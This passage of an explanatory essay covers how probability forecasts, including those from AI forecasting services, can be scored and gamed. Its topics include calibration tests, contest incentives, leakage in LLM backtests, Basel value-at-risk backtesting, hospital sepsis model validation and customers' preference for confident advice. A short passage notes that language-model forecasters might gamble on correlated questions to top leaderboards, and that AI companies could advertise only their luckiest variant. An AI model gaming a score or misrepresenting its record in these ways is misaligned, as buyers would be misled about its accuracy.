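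**Limiting the forecaster's computing power.** Sandroni's forecaster may need an unrealistic amount of computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a test that reads the outcomes as a binary code for a large number followed by its prime factors. A forecaster who gave the correct factors a very low probability fails if they appear. A true expert rarely fails, because outcomes that really are improbable rarely happen. An ignorant forecaster who could pass on every sequence would be able to factor large numbers, and much commercial encryption depends on that being hard.

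This result is reassuring in principle, but it shows only that some tests are too hard to fool. It doesn't protect ordinary calibration tests, since tossing a coin between two forecasts requires almost no computing.

A test can resist ignorant forecasters by using more than the record of forecasts and outcomes. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that a test which seldom rejects correct forecasts can do this only if it uses predictions contingent on data that have not yet arrived. The tester might ask, for example, what the forecaster would say next month if this month's deliveries all came late. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) instead lets the tester start with beliefs about how the world works. This test rejects some true experts in cases where the tester would soon have learned the probabilities without help. A commercial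 buyer might accept that, since those experts would add little.

### Small lies that improve calibration

Calibration scores can also give a forecaster who knows the probabilities a reason to misreport them. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*. Suppose the first 100 deliveries each have a 50% chance of being late, the next 100 are certain to be on time, and the last 100 are certain to be late. An honest expert forecasts 50%, then 0%, then 100%. If 56 of the first 100 are late, the 50% forecasts look 6 points too low.

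The expert can hide this by also saying 50% for 12 of the deliveries that are certain to be on time. Then 56 of the 112 deliveries forecast at 50% are late, which is exactly half. This worsens the average Brier score over all 300 deliveries by 0.01, so a buyer who looks at both scores would see that the expert achieved perfect calibration by making less accurate forecasts.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that the problem affects all previously known calibration measures. A forecaster who replaces every forecast with the average forecast never gets a worse calibration score and often gets a better one. The paper's own measure splits the forecasts into those below and those above a cut-off, squares the difference between the expected and actual number of events in each group, and adds the two squares. The score is the average of this sum over all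 possible cut-offs, with a fixed scaling for the number of forecasts. Honest forecasts get the best expected score on this measure if the outcomes are independent.

That proof requires the forecaster to submit all the forecasts before any outcome is known. Gokul and colleagues prove that no sound calibration measure can be perfectly truthful when outcomes arrive between forecasts, though some can make the reward for lying extremely small. A buyer can avoid this problem by collecting a month's forecasts on the first day of the month. X would still do well on the new measure, so the buyer needs the Brier score too.

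### When only first place pays

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. But when only the top scorer wins a prize, a different forecast can give them a better chance of winning.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, imagine two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. By saying 95% instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, raising their expected chance of winning to 80% but worsening their expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that a forecaster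 who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He modelled both the games and what the other entrants were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Gambling works even better when many questions depend on one event, because a single lucky guess improves the score on all of them. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about 2025, such as whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depended on who would win the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster would average over both results, but one who wanted to top the leaderboard would pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain.

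In their simplified version, a hidden coin toss replaces the election. Every event has a two-thirds chance of happening if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. One forecaster always says two-thirds, another always says one-third, and an honest one says 50%. The honest forecaster's expected logarithmic penalty is 0.69 per question either way. The other two each expect 0.64 if their guess about the coin is right and 0.87 if it is wrong, an average of about 0.75. The honest forecaster therefore does best on average, but with enough questions, the one who guessed the coin correctly almost always gets the best score.

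A leaderboard that customers use to pick the top system works like a contest with one prize. Even if no developer gambles on purpose, a board with hundreds of entries will include some whose biases happen to suit the year's events. Paleka and colleagues write that it's unclear whether current language models use such strategies, since the models' answers are not very consistent with one another. They recommend testing over several separate periods, so that one election affects only one test.

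Contest organisers can also change the prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without any randomness can always make honesty strictly better than lying. There are only a few possible winners but infinitely many possible forecasts, so some lies cost nothing. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two forecasters and one event, each one's chance of winning is

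$$\frac{1 + \text{rival's Brier score} - \text{own Brier score}}{2}.$$

In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if they say 80% and a 49.4% chance if they say 95%. But the lottery barely favours the better forecaster. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. However, honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, so the guarantee doesn't cover questions that all depend on one election.

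Buyers could more simply pay each service according to its own score instead of giving the whole contract to the leader. They should be careful about paying for scores relative to other entrants, because a forecaster could open fake accounts, fill them with bad forecasts, and look better by comparison (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021, *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*).

### How the answers get into a backtest

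In a backtest, a model forecasts past events, so its score may partly reflect knowledge of what happened. Information about the outcome can leak through the choice of questions, the search results or the model's training data.

The choice of questions can give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher already knows the answer in 2025, it must be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way and required no forecasting, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial.

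Questions that researchers generate from old news articles can also hint at their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues is whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the level of detail suggests that the answer is yes.

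To measure the problem, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from the same dataset and gave it no news. Their main text reports accuracy above 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50%, and their appendix reports up to 80% on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. The same method reached only 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions. The model had no information about the events, so its success on the news questions probably came from clues in the wording.

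Search engines can also reveal later information, even when a search is limited to earlier dates. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned an article, supposedly from January, that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even when pages are dated correctly, their order can hint at later events, because the search engine ranks them using later data. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

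Training data are the hardest source to check, since developers' stated cut-off dates are approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date and place. They caution that this answer could have been a guess, because the press was already discussing the meeting in October.

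Even a partial memory of the outcome can distort a score. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40% chance, and the event happened. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09, a three-quarters reduction in error. This calculation comes from *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), which tries to measure such leakage and correct for it.

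The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie tested this check on five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so the models could not have memorised any outcome. Four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 relative to the crowd's Brier score. Models know less about events further past their cut-off, which produces the same pattern in the scores as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that researchers can't separate the two from scores alone, however many questions they have.

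A researcher can use two methods to separate leakage, which is a model's memory of outcomes from its training data, from the ordinary ageing of its knowledge. If the training cut-off date is known, the researcher can look for a sudden change in accuracy there, because legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memory of outcomes stops at the cut-off. The researcher can also compare the model with a similar one trained too early to know any of the outcomes. If both lose accuracy on later questions at the same rate, the loss is ordinary ageing. Any extra loss in the first model measures its leakage, which the researcher can then subtract from its score.

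In tests on pairs of models, one of which had been deliberately trained on leaked answers, these methods detected the leakage and found none in the clean model. Among leading commercial models, they found one clear case of leakage. They found no significant leakage at the cut-off in five models that would have looked suspicious under the standard check. They could still have missed small amounts, and they overstate leakage when the comparison model is too weak. Adjusted backtests are useful for choosing which services to try, but a buyer still needs live forecasts to confirm the choice.

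### Choosing which questions to answer

A forecaster can also improve its score on live forecasts by choosing which questions to answer. Forecaster Y earned a Brier score of 0.17 on all 100 suppliers. If Y had answered only for the 50 it rated as safer, its score would have been 0.09, but the manufacturer would have had no forecasts for the riskier suppliers.

Sempere and Lawsen work out which questions a forecaster should skip to protect an average Brier score. If the average so far is *p*(1 − *p*), the forecaster should skip every event whose chance lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even when they know the chance exactly. For Y's average of 0.17, this means skipping everything between about 22% and 78%. Any forecast between 41% and 59% would make Y's average worse whatever happened. Customers often most want advice on questions this uncertain.

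Scoring forecasters relative to the crowd reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen. Forecasting 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025, which lowers the forecaster's average if they usually win by more. Adding up the leads instead of averaging them rewards this correct forecast. But Sempere and Lawsen show that when the score is the forecaster's lead over the other entrants' average score, copying the crowd's average forecast is better than leaving a question blank. Forecasters then have a reason to answer every question, including those they know nothing about.

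A buyer can instead score each skipped question as if the forecaster had given the baseline forecast. Skipping then adds nothing to the forecaster's skill score, and a forecaster who disagrees with the baseline always expects to score better by answering honestly.

Sellers can also choose which results to publish. In an old stock-tipping fraud, the swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week, the swindler writes only to those who received the correct tip, again splitting them in half. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct tips in a row. Each tip arrived before the outcome, so checking the dates wouldn't expose the fraud. Similarly, an AI company could run many versions of a forecaster and advertise the one that did best.

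The manufacturer can prevent most of this by writing the list of questions itself, defining what counts as late, and requiring a forecast for every supplier by a fixed date. It should save and score all the forecasts itself, and record which model and software produced them. Researchers often leave out these details. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found substantial gaps, including missing descriptions of the software around the model.

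The buyer must also decide in advance when to score each question. Suppose the manufacturer asks whether each supplier will go out of business before 2030 and scores the answers as they become known. Every question that resolves early will resolve as yes, because nobody can confirm a no until 2030. A service that exaggerates the risk of bankruptcy would therefore score well until then. The manufacturer should wait until the deadline to score all the questions together, or ask questions with earlier deadlines, such as whether each supplier will still be in business at the end of the year.

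## Do organisations that buy predictions in bulk score them?

Writing the questions and saving and scoring every forecast takes work, and a household with 20 questions a year won't bother. Some large organisations have much better reasons to, because they receive thousands of predictions a year, lose money or patients when the predictions are wrong, and can punish or replace whoever made them. Bank supervisors, who receive forecasts rather than buying them, have scored them routinely since the 1990s. A few investment funds tie payments or trades to scores, but many hospitals installed predictive software without testing it.

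### How supervisors grade a bank's view of its own risk

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. International rules from the Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors, let a bank calculate part of this requirement with its own risk model. A bank that reports less risk can hold less capital, so the supervisor needs a way to check the model.

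Each day the bank estimates its value-at-risk, the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. This is a probability forecast in which the rules fix the probability and the bank chooses the size of the loss. Supervisors count the exceptions, which are the days in the past 250 on which the bank lost more than it had estimated. An accurate model should produce 2.5 a year on average. Bankers call this backtesting, but the bank makes each estimate before the trading day, so it is delayed and aggregate scoring rather than a backtest in the sense used for AI models.

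The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, sorts the results into green, amber and red zones and multiplies the bank's capital requirement according to the zone. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for each possible cut-off.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Accurate models with at least this many | Models with a true 2% rate that have fewer | Models with a true 3% rate that have fewer |
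|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | – | – | – |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 4.1% | 61.6% | 23.7% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.4% | 86.9% | 52.4% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% | 93.4% | 66.3% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about one accurate model in nine and still accept 44% of the models that fail twice as often as they should. With a cut-off of ten, they would reject almost no accurate models but accept nearly all of the bad ones. The Committee found no single cut-off that kept both errors low, so it created the amber zone, where supervisors ask for more information and usually raise the requirement. In the red zone they raise it automatically or forbid the model.

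A year of trading produces too few outcomes to reliably tell a true 2% rate from a stated 1%. By the usual statistical standards, that takes roughly 1,000 independent trading days, or four years. The supervisors chose to impose a graduated penalty based on one year of weak evidence, and a buyer of AI forecasts could do the same.

The Committee's rules also block some of the tactics that forecasters use elsewhere. A day with no estimate counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by skipping difficult days. Supervisors count exceptions twice, once against the actual result and once against the result the bank would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions, and use the larger count. The second count matters because traders who sell during a fall change the outcome that the model was forecasting.

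Each trading desk also has its own test. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must calculate its capital with the supervisors' standard formula instead of the bank's model. The same happens if its losses exceed a less extreme estimate more than 30 times in a year. Losses should exceed that estimate on 2.5% of days.

### Did the penalty make banks honest?

The Committee chose the multipliers to correct for a bank underestimating its losses. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the loss the bank expected to exceed on 1% of days is exceeded on 2%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the true 1% loss is about 13% larger than the bank's estimate, so the multiplier rises by 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70. The increase makes up the missing capital from then on, but the bank has already benefited from holding too little.

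A rough calculation with the Committee's published probabilities suggests that the multiplier alone rewards a bank for slightly understating its risk. Suppose a bank understates its risk by 12%, so that it has exceptions on 2% of days. Its multiplier averages about 1.66, against 1.53 for an accurate bank, but it still holds about 4% less capital. A bank that overstates its risk by 20% almost never has five exceptions, but it holds about 18% more capital than the accurate bank. The multiplier therefore isn't a proper score, because a bank that cared only about its average capital requirement would do best to understate its risk slightly. The supervisor's power to withdraw the model might deter it.

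For years, though, banks overstated their risk. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, studied six large American banks between January 1998 and March 2000. At four of them, the average estimate was from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days. Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found an even larger gap at the six biggest Canadian banks. Over 7,354 trading days, losses should have exceeded the banks' estimates 74 times but did so only twice.

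The evidence that banks overstated their risk to avoid the penalty is weak, because overstatement requires far more capital than avoiding a higher multiplier could save. Perignon and colleagues attribute the overstatement to extreme caution and to banks underestimating how far gains and losses in different businesses offset each other. The scoring also made banks look more cautious than they were. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, point out that trading results at the time included fees and commissions, while the risk estimates covered only changes in the value of the banks' positions. The extra income made exceptions rarer, and the present rules leave fees out of the results. Banks may also have wanted to avoid the questions that follow an exception, which take up managers' time and embarrass them.

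The more serious failure was that the estimates barely moved when markets did. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that nearly all the exceptions at the six banks they studied fell between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. At two banks, the average loss beyond the estimate was about as large as the average estimate. The count of exceptions does not reflect the size of these losses, since a loss one dollar over the estimate counts the same as a loss of twice the estimate.

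They also found that the banks' models, which tracked thousands of market prices, did no better than a simple baseline forecast, a statistical formula called GARCH that used only each bank's recent profits and losses. In the 1998 turmoil, the formula's estimates rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own estimates changed by between −20% and +30%. Over the whole period, the formula's estimates were lower on average, yet losses exceeded them on about 1% of days, the intended rate.

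O'Brien and Szerszen found the same pattern on a larger scale at five large American banks, which they followed from the early 2000s through the financial crisis that began in 2007. Over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%. But the banks had almost no exceptions before June 2007 and far too many afterwards, often in clusters. Their estimates were too high for years and then too low when supervisors most needed them, and these errors offset each other in the average. The models relied on one to five years of price history, so data from calm years kept the estimates low well into the crisis. The models still predicted the next day's swings in profit better than GARCH did.

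Incentives probably made this worse. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly reports from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the expected 0.63, but this average again combined very different periods, with 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009. When a bank's own capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. A bank short of capital saves money now by understating its risk, and the penalty comes months later, when raising money may be cheaper.

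Poor models could produce the same correlation if they happened to fail when capital was short. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks just below and just above the line between four and five exceptions, whose models are unlikely to differ much in quality. Those just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five already faces most of the amber zone's penalties. This fits deliberate understatement of risk, though some banks above the line may still have been going through the market shock that caused their earlier exceptions.

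So the same rule coincided with too much caution in good years and too little in bad ones. The delay in scoring partly explains why there was too little caution in bad years.

Supervisors still apply it. Buttle (2026) reports in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* that exceptions at American banks more than doubled in the volatile third quarter of 2026. Banks may always choose the standard formula over their own models, and Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS have switched to it under the newest version of the rules. Temporary relief in June did little to encourage European banks to use models, according to Bautzer (2026) in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*. In March the American regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC) proposed their own revision, and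 other countries may follow with looser rules. But Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expect only a small increase in the use of models.

It's hard to tell how much of this retreat the scoring caused, because the reforms also made models more expensive in other ways, for example by charging extra for risks with few observed prices. But the retreat shows that tighter scoring may leave a buyer with fewer forecasts rather than better ones if the forecaster can opt out of the test and give a standard answer.

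### Hospitals had the outcomes and often didn't look

Hospitals are in some ways better placed than bank supervisors to score predictions, because they own the records that show whether a prediction came true. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, built a model into its software that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors want to catch early. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before an independent team published a large test of it.

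*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured how often a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who didn't, which would be 50% by chance. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%, but the study found 63%. With alerts set at a score of 6, the software flagged 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the software missed two-thirds of all sepsis cases.

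The hospital needed less than a year of its own data for this. About 2,550 of the stays involved sepsis. A hospital a tenth of the size would have had around 255 cases in the same period, enough to estimate the figure to within about 4 points and easily tell 63% from 76%. So a lack of outcomes can't explain why so many hospitals relied on the seller's numbers.

The test led Epic to overhaul the model in 2022 and to start recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and only 44% had checked them for bias. So roughly a quarter of all the hospitals were using predictions whose accuracy they had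 not checked locally.

Hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to test their models. This suggests that staff and money matter more than access to outcomes. Testing a sepsis model, for example, requires analysts to decide which patients count as having sepsis, match them with their old scores, and allow for predicted crises that doctors prevented through treatment. It is also hard to tell from a "yes" in the survey how thorough the test was or whether the hospital would have switched off a model that performed badly.

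### Funds that put money on the score

Investment funds have less excuse for not scoring predictions, because the market gives them an outcome every day. Numerai, a hedge fund in San Francisco, has built its business on scoring other people's predictions. It gives outside data scientists free financial data with the company names removed, and they predict which shares will do better than others. They can stake a cryptocurrency on their predictions, and the fund gives predictions with larger stakes more weight in the combined model it uses for trading.

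Under the rules in use in 2025, Numerai scored each round over about 20 trading days and paid out only once the result was known. Entrants with good scores received more of the currency they had staked, and those with bad scores lost up to 5% of their stake in a round. A swindler who tried the stock-tipping fraud described earlier by sending in 1,024 opposing predictions would lose about as much on the bad ones as they gained on the good ones.

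Numerai also pays for what a prediction adds to those it already has. An entrant whose predictions match everyone else's may be accurate and still be of little value to the fund. For a bulk buyer, the predictions it already has are a sensible baseline, and a stricter one than the usual baseline of how often the outcome occurs.

It still takes time to tell skill from luck. Numerai opens new rounds several times a week, but predictions made on neighbouring days cover nearly the same 20 trading days. A year contains only about a dozen such periods that don't overlap, so 200 scored rounds provide much less evidence of skill than 200 independent rounds would.

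Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge funds, built a forecaster for its own use. Its 2025 technical report, *AIA Forecaster*, describes a system in which several AI agents research a question separately and another agent reconciles their answers. In a backtest on two ForecastBench rounds, it had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Information from after the forecast date had leaked into about 1.65% of its search results.

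Bridgewater also tested the system live on 64 prediction markets in August 2025. It scored 0.1002, but according to the report, 64 markets are too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market price. By the formula for comparing two forecasters, 64 independent events with a 30% chance would reliably reveal only an error of about 30 percentage points or more, which is larger than anyone expects from a market price. On a larger set of questions from heavily traded markets, the system did worse than the price, but combining the two did better than the price alone. The improvement from combining them is the more useful result for a fund that trades, because it means the system's forecasts contain information that the price leaves out.

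### How AI forecasting firms get paid

Bridgewater makes forecasts for its own use, so it has good reason to score them. Start-ups including FutureSearch, Preseen, Mantic and Cassi instead sell AI forecasts to other people.

FutureSearch charges by the forecast, and the price is the same whether or not the forecast turns out to be right. In July 2026 a question about whether colds would become half as common by 2040 cost Astral Codex Ten 8 dollars in credits. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring but doesn't show that any of them is right, and nobody will be able to score the answers for 14 years.

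Some of the firms also trade, and trading profits depend more directly on accuracy than subscription fees do. Preseen's founder claimed to have turned 35 dollars into 2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market by 25%. If every bet were fair, the chance of turning 35 dollars into 2 million would be at most one in 57,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation unless a great many people tried. But these are founders' own accounts, and a buyer can't check whether they leave out losing bets. Preseen's founder also said the result couldn't be repeated, because the system had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

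An accurate forecaster can therefore either sell a prediction or bet on it. Where a large market exists, betting is probably worth more. Buyers should expect to find the best value on questions that no market covers, such as the manufacturer's deliveries, but the seller's public record is least informative on those questions.

The firms do publish records of their accuracy. FutureSearch posts live scores comparing itself with competitors on thousands of questions, though it chooses the questions and runs the comparison. Mantic, Preseen and Cassi cite contests run by other people, which are harder for a firm to skew in its favour, but the rankings are noisy. Preseen's bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and was 40th midway through the summer one, while Mantic's was in the top ten both times.

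None of the four appears to have published a contract in which the fee depends on a score, though a bulk buyer could write one without difficulty. For example, the manufacturer could agree to pay forecaster Y 1,000 dollars for each 0.01 by which Y's monthly Brier score beats a forecast of 30% for every supplier, and Y could agree to repay the same amount for each 0.01 it falls short. Y's usual lead of 0.04 would earn 4,000 dollars a month on average. On the same terms, Z would earn 3,000 dollars and X would earn nothing, because X also forecasts 30% for every supplier. With 100 independent deliveries, luck would typically move Y's monthly payment up or down by about 1,650 dollars. Over a year, Y's payments would average 48,000 dollars in total, with typical swings of about 5,700. Because the Brier score is proper and the baseline is fixed in advance, Y would have no reason to shade its forecasts.

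A seller might still refuse because it would be taking on the manufacturer's risk, and a strike at one port could wipe out several months of fees. It would also have to trust the manufacturer's account of which deliveries were late. Both problems have ordinary commercial solutions, such as a cap on the payment and a shared delivery log, but these cost more than an 8-dollar forecast.

### Why good forecasts go unused

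A well-known objection is that none of this matters much because people in charge ignore accurate forecasts anyway. Skilled human forecasters have been available for more than a decade, but few companies or governments use them regularly. Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it. One explanation is that keeping score threatens powerful people by putting their own judgment on record. Another is that a good average means little to somebody who faces a single large decision. A forecast also gives the chance that something will happen, when the person deciding wants to know what to do. Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser early in the pandemic, reportedly found explanations of how the virus would spread more useful than percentages.

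Astral Codex Ten offers some hope that AI will change this, because hiring human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, and people may accept "11%" from a machine when it would sound falsely precise from a person. But the author is pessimistic about politics, where many policies survive although hardly any experts support them. The author also gives an example from their own movement, which is spending heavily to bring about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with a particular kind of technical verification. FutureSearch and Preseen put the chance of such a treaty at 1% and 2.2%, but the author did not change course, reasoning that the question was too different from those on which the systems had proved accurate.

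That may well be a good reason, but a decision-maker can give it for almost any important question, since important questions tend to be unusual. The weather customers who stayed with a less accurate provider could not give that reason, because they could have compared thousands of similar forecasts.

The bank supervisors and Numerai avoided the problem by deciding what to do before they saw the score. Five exceptions raise a bank's multiplier, and a bad round reduces an entrant's stake, so nobody has to persuade a senior person to believe the forecaster or admit a mistake. A hospital that finds its sepsis model is weak still has to decide what to do, and the people deciding may include someone who approved the purchase.

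Whether an organisation scores predictions also depends partly on who bears the consequences of bad ones. Numerai loses its investors' money on bad predictions, and supervisors answer for bank failures. In a hospital, patients bear most of the harm from a missed case of sepsis, while the department that would pay for the analysts gains little directly from their work. A hospital with its own researchers will sometimes run the test anyway, as Michigan did, and one published test was enough to change a product that hundreds of other hospitals had bought.

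The organisations that scored forecasts and acted on the results also asked the same narrow question repeatedly and learned the outcome within days or weeks, as the manufacturer did with its delivery forecasts. The objection that forecasts are ignored is strongest for decisions that don't fit this pattern, such as whether to enter a new market.

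## Do customers reward calibrated advice or confident advice?

Most people who buy advice don't record forecasts or write contracts based on forecast scores. They often choose between advisers by how sure each one sounds, because they can observe little else before paying. If they prefer whoever sounds surest, advisers who state honest probabilities lose customers to those who exaggerate their confidence.

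### Selling guesses about strangers' weight

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, created small markets for advice to test whether customers reward calibration or confidence. Ariely (2009), in *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*, describes what appears to be the first of that paper's three experiments. Volunteers guessed the weights of people in photographs and earned money for correct answers. Before each guess, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers, who had divided 100% among ten-pound ranges. One adviser might give 70% to 170–179 pounds and 15% to each neighbouring range, while another put 100% on a single range. Buyers saw the percentages before choosing, but not the ranges, so they knew how confident each adviser was but not what weight the adviser had guessed.

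Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence* quotes a New Scientist report on an experiment in which the more confident advisers sold more advice. Over the rounds, advisers made their estimates increasingly precise, but no more accurate. Buyers took past mistakes into account but gave more weight to confidence.

In the second experiment, each customer dealt with a single adviser and could only buy or decline. Advisers were still overconfident, and this still helped them sell, but their overconfidence no longer grew from round to round. In the third experiment, competition still increased overconfidence even though advisers varied in quality, which might have let good ones stand out without exaggerating.

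Trusting a confident adviser can be reasonable. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, note that confident people usually perform somewhat better, probably because competence produces both confidence and success. But people also rely on confidence when they know it is uninformative. In an experiment that Moore ran with Elizabeth Tenney and Jennifer Logg, they told some people that they had done well on a maths test and others that they had done badly, regardless of how they had actually done. The two groups then did about equally well on a second test, but observers who knew that the confidence had been assigned at random still bet on the confident group.

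The preference for confident advice extends to probabilities. Wake Forest University (2001) reported experiments in which students read forecasts from fictional financial advisers, who gave the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. Two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser. A manufacturer with the same preference would pick the overconfident forecaster Z over Y.

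Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that some advisers overstate their confidence on purpose because they expect to benefit from it. Alex Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (to a Fault)* (2021) found that people giving advice were more overconfident than people making the same judgments privately. Advisers exaggerated most when others would assess their competence and looking competent was in their interest. They kept exaggerating even after the people they advised had punished them for it, so some advisers overestimate how much customers like exaggeration.

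Customers may also tolerate some expressions of uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons gave people a numerical estimate, with or without a range around it, and in nearly all their experiments people were at least as willing to follow the estimate when it came with a range. People may not have taken the range as a sign of ignorance because it still came with a definite best guess.

Some customers even distrust high confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who score well on a test of reflective thinking tend to see it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation is predictable. It also found that advisers can look more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence falls. Varied confidence is a reasonable sign that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but an ignorant forecaster can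 vary its numbers at random.

### When buyers learn who was right

Confident advisers lose credibility once people see their mistakes. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues, 2007), people judged two witnesses to a car accident. According to The Psychologist, they believed the confident witness more at first, but found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about something else that day. In follow-up work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they see evidence of how well the two match.

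Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied that evidence directly. Their participants also guessed weights from photographs, each with help from one fictional adviser. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure that the weight fell within a ten-pound range, and unconfident advisers were 30% sure. Half of each kind were right about all of the first five photographs, and the other half were wrong about all five.

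In the first experiment, 184 participants saw the true weight after each of those five guesses. Confidence lowered the credibility ratings of advisers who were always wrong, from 2.84 to 2.23 out of 5, and slightly raised those of advisers who were always right, from 3.67 to 4.00.

The second experiment, with 377 participants, varied people's access to feedback on the adviser. Some got it free, some got none, and some could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket, which was half the maximum they could win on that photograph. The table shows how far people moved their own estimates towards the adviser's, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

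| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the differences in the other two rows are statistically significant. With free feedback, people followed accurate advisers more closely, moving 0.82 of the way towards them and 0.53 of the way towards inaccurate ones. The second figure is surprisingly high, given that those advisers had been wrong every time. Participants in the first experiment were about as forgiving, and they had been told that advisers worked from better photographs.

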